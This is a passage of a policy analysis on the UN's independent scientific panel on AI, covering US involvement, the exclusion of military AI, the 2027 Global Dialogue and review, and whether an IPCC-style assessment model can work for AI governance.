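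The United States has still kept taking part. It sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva five months after voting against the panel's members, and Center on International Cooperation researcher Joris de Mooij writes of a narrow American deal with China on AI incidents. Washington seems willing to discuss specific dangers but not to give the UN authority over them. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, has called for licensing, but a US executive order issued in June rules out mandatory licensing under its own scheme for advanced AI. An official who wants to dismiss the panel could present Bengio's view as its real purpose.

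The Security Council meeting also showed how hard it is to exclude military AI from the panel's mandate. The UN General Assembly limited both the panel and the Global Dialogue to the "non-military domain". This probably made resolution 79/325 easier to pass, since few powerful countries want outsiders to review their weapons. But as Guterres said in Geneva, AI "does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips as everyone else.

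The UN panel's members can study how an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, but not the implications of an army using such an agent. States are discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere, but excluding military uses still weakens the panel's account of why countries compete over AI. A government that fears losing a military advantage is unlikely to slow down because of evidence about civilian uses.

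### The decisions due in 2027

Governments can already question the panel's co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but these exchanges don't have to lead to a decision. The second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is meant to produce an agreement. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

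This will be the closest the UN AI panel has come to having a negotiation to inform. However, the resolution requires the Dialogue's co-chairs to take account of earlier summaries and contributions "from other stakeholders", without mentioning the panel's reports. The timing is also awkward, because the members will present their first full annual report at the Dialogue itself. If governments do most of the drafting before May, they will have to rely on the preliminary report and the thematic briefs. De Mooij suggests using the panel's work to guide the consultations from the start. The members could help by sharing drafts of their main findings a few months early, which would also let outside experts review them.

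At the September review, the General Assembly "may" decide whether the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue continue. It could renew them, change them, end them or make no decision. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if governments fail to agree. Since the members' terms run until February 2029, the panel might carry on, but donors could hesitate to pay for a body with an uncertain future. Guterres, who proposed the members and championed their first report, leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to make the case for keeping the panel.

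Governments seem more likely to renew the panel than to abolish it, because the General Assembly appointed its members by a large majority. The greater danger may be that they change its terms. They could use the review to require that outside reviewers check reports and that members publish their interests, which would help the panel. They could also use it to give themselves the power to approve the panel's summaries, which would make it slower and less independent.

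### The argument for copying the IPCC

People who want an IPCC for AI usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Governments lack a shared picture of AI.
2. The IPCC gave them a shared picture of the climate.
3. A shared picture helps governments act together.
4. The IPCC's method will also work for AI.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes governments and companies as divided over the risks of AI, the safeguards and who should set them. A sceptic could argue that governments disagree mostly because they want different things. A government that cares more about getting computing power than about loss of control may have read the same evidence as everyone else. Participants at the Brookings discussion even thought that international forums were converging on a common set of risks, partly because of the Safety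 Report and the UN AI panel's report.

Governments can agree on a list of risks without knowing how serious each one is. The UN AI panel's members write that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. Governments therefore need a shared assessment of the risks, although the need is smallest for the United States and China, whose decisions matter most.

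The IPCC's account of the climate is less widely shared than its admirers suggest. Two months after governments approved the summary of the 1.5°C report line by line, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at climate talks in Poland. Approval therefore means less than it seems to. Still, the four countries were arguing about wording and produced no rival assessment. Five years later in Dubai, they all accepted a decision containing the IPCC's figures. Governments that dislike the IPCC's findings have mostly had to argue about what to do with them, as a shared account is meant to ensure.

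The claim that a shared understanding leads to joint action is much weaker. Oweke thinks climate change shows that a body with both scientific credibility and political legitimacy can spur collective action. But in 1990 the IPCC's scientists described the effect of cutting carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by more than 60%, and those emissions have since risen by more than 60%. Governments have received six assessments without achieving a lasting fall in global emissions.

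Defenders of the IPCC can reply that emissions would have risen further without it. UN projections of warming by 2100 have come down since the Paris Agreement, though much of that decline is due to cheap solar and wind power. The ozone panels also show that governments can act quickly on expert advice. But those governments had affordable substitutes and a treaty they could tighten, and these probably mattered more than the quality of the reports. A shared assessment makes cooperation easier once governments have a reason to cooperate, but it seldom gives them that reason.

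Whether the method would work for AI depends on the question. AI changes faster than the climate, the evidence about it is harder to check, and the findings can be harder to turn into decisions. Negotiators could copy "43% by 2030" into a text because emissions have a unit. The risk of losing control of AI doesn't have one yet, so nobody can give governments a similar target for reducing it. Bommasani also observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which is where governments might most need to act together.

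Bommasani proposes instead that NeurIPS, the AI research conference, lead efforts to build scientific consensus. This would involve far more researchers than a panel of 40, and governments couldn't end it with a vote. However, governments would have no part in it and little reason to listen. Many of the field's leading researchers also work for AI companies. The proposal would work better as a supplement to the UN AI panel than as a replacement. Researchers at NeurIPS could establish how far their field agrees on a question, and the panel could take the answer to governments.

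The method is most likely to work for narrow questions with measurable answers. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Incident reporting is another candidate, since Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for it at the same meeting. Scientists would need data that companies seldom publish, so participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted a centre independent of governments and industry to collect and share it. If governments asked the UN AI panel now what should count as an AI incident, they could have an answer before they meet in New York.
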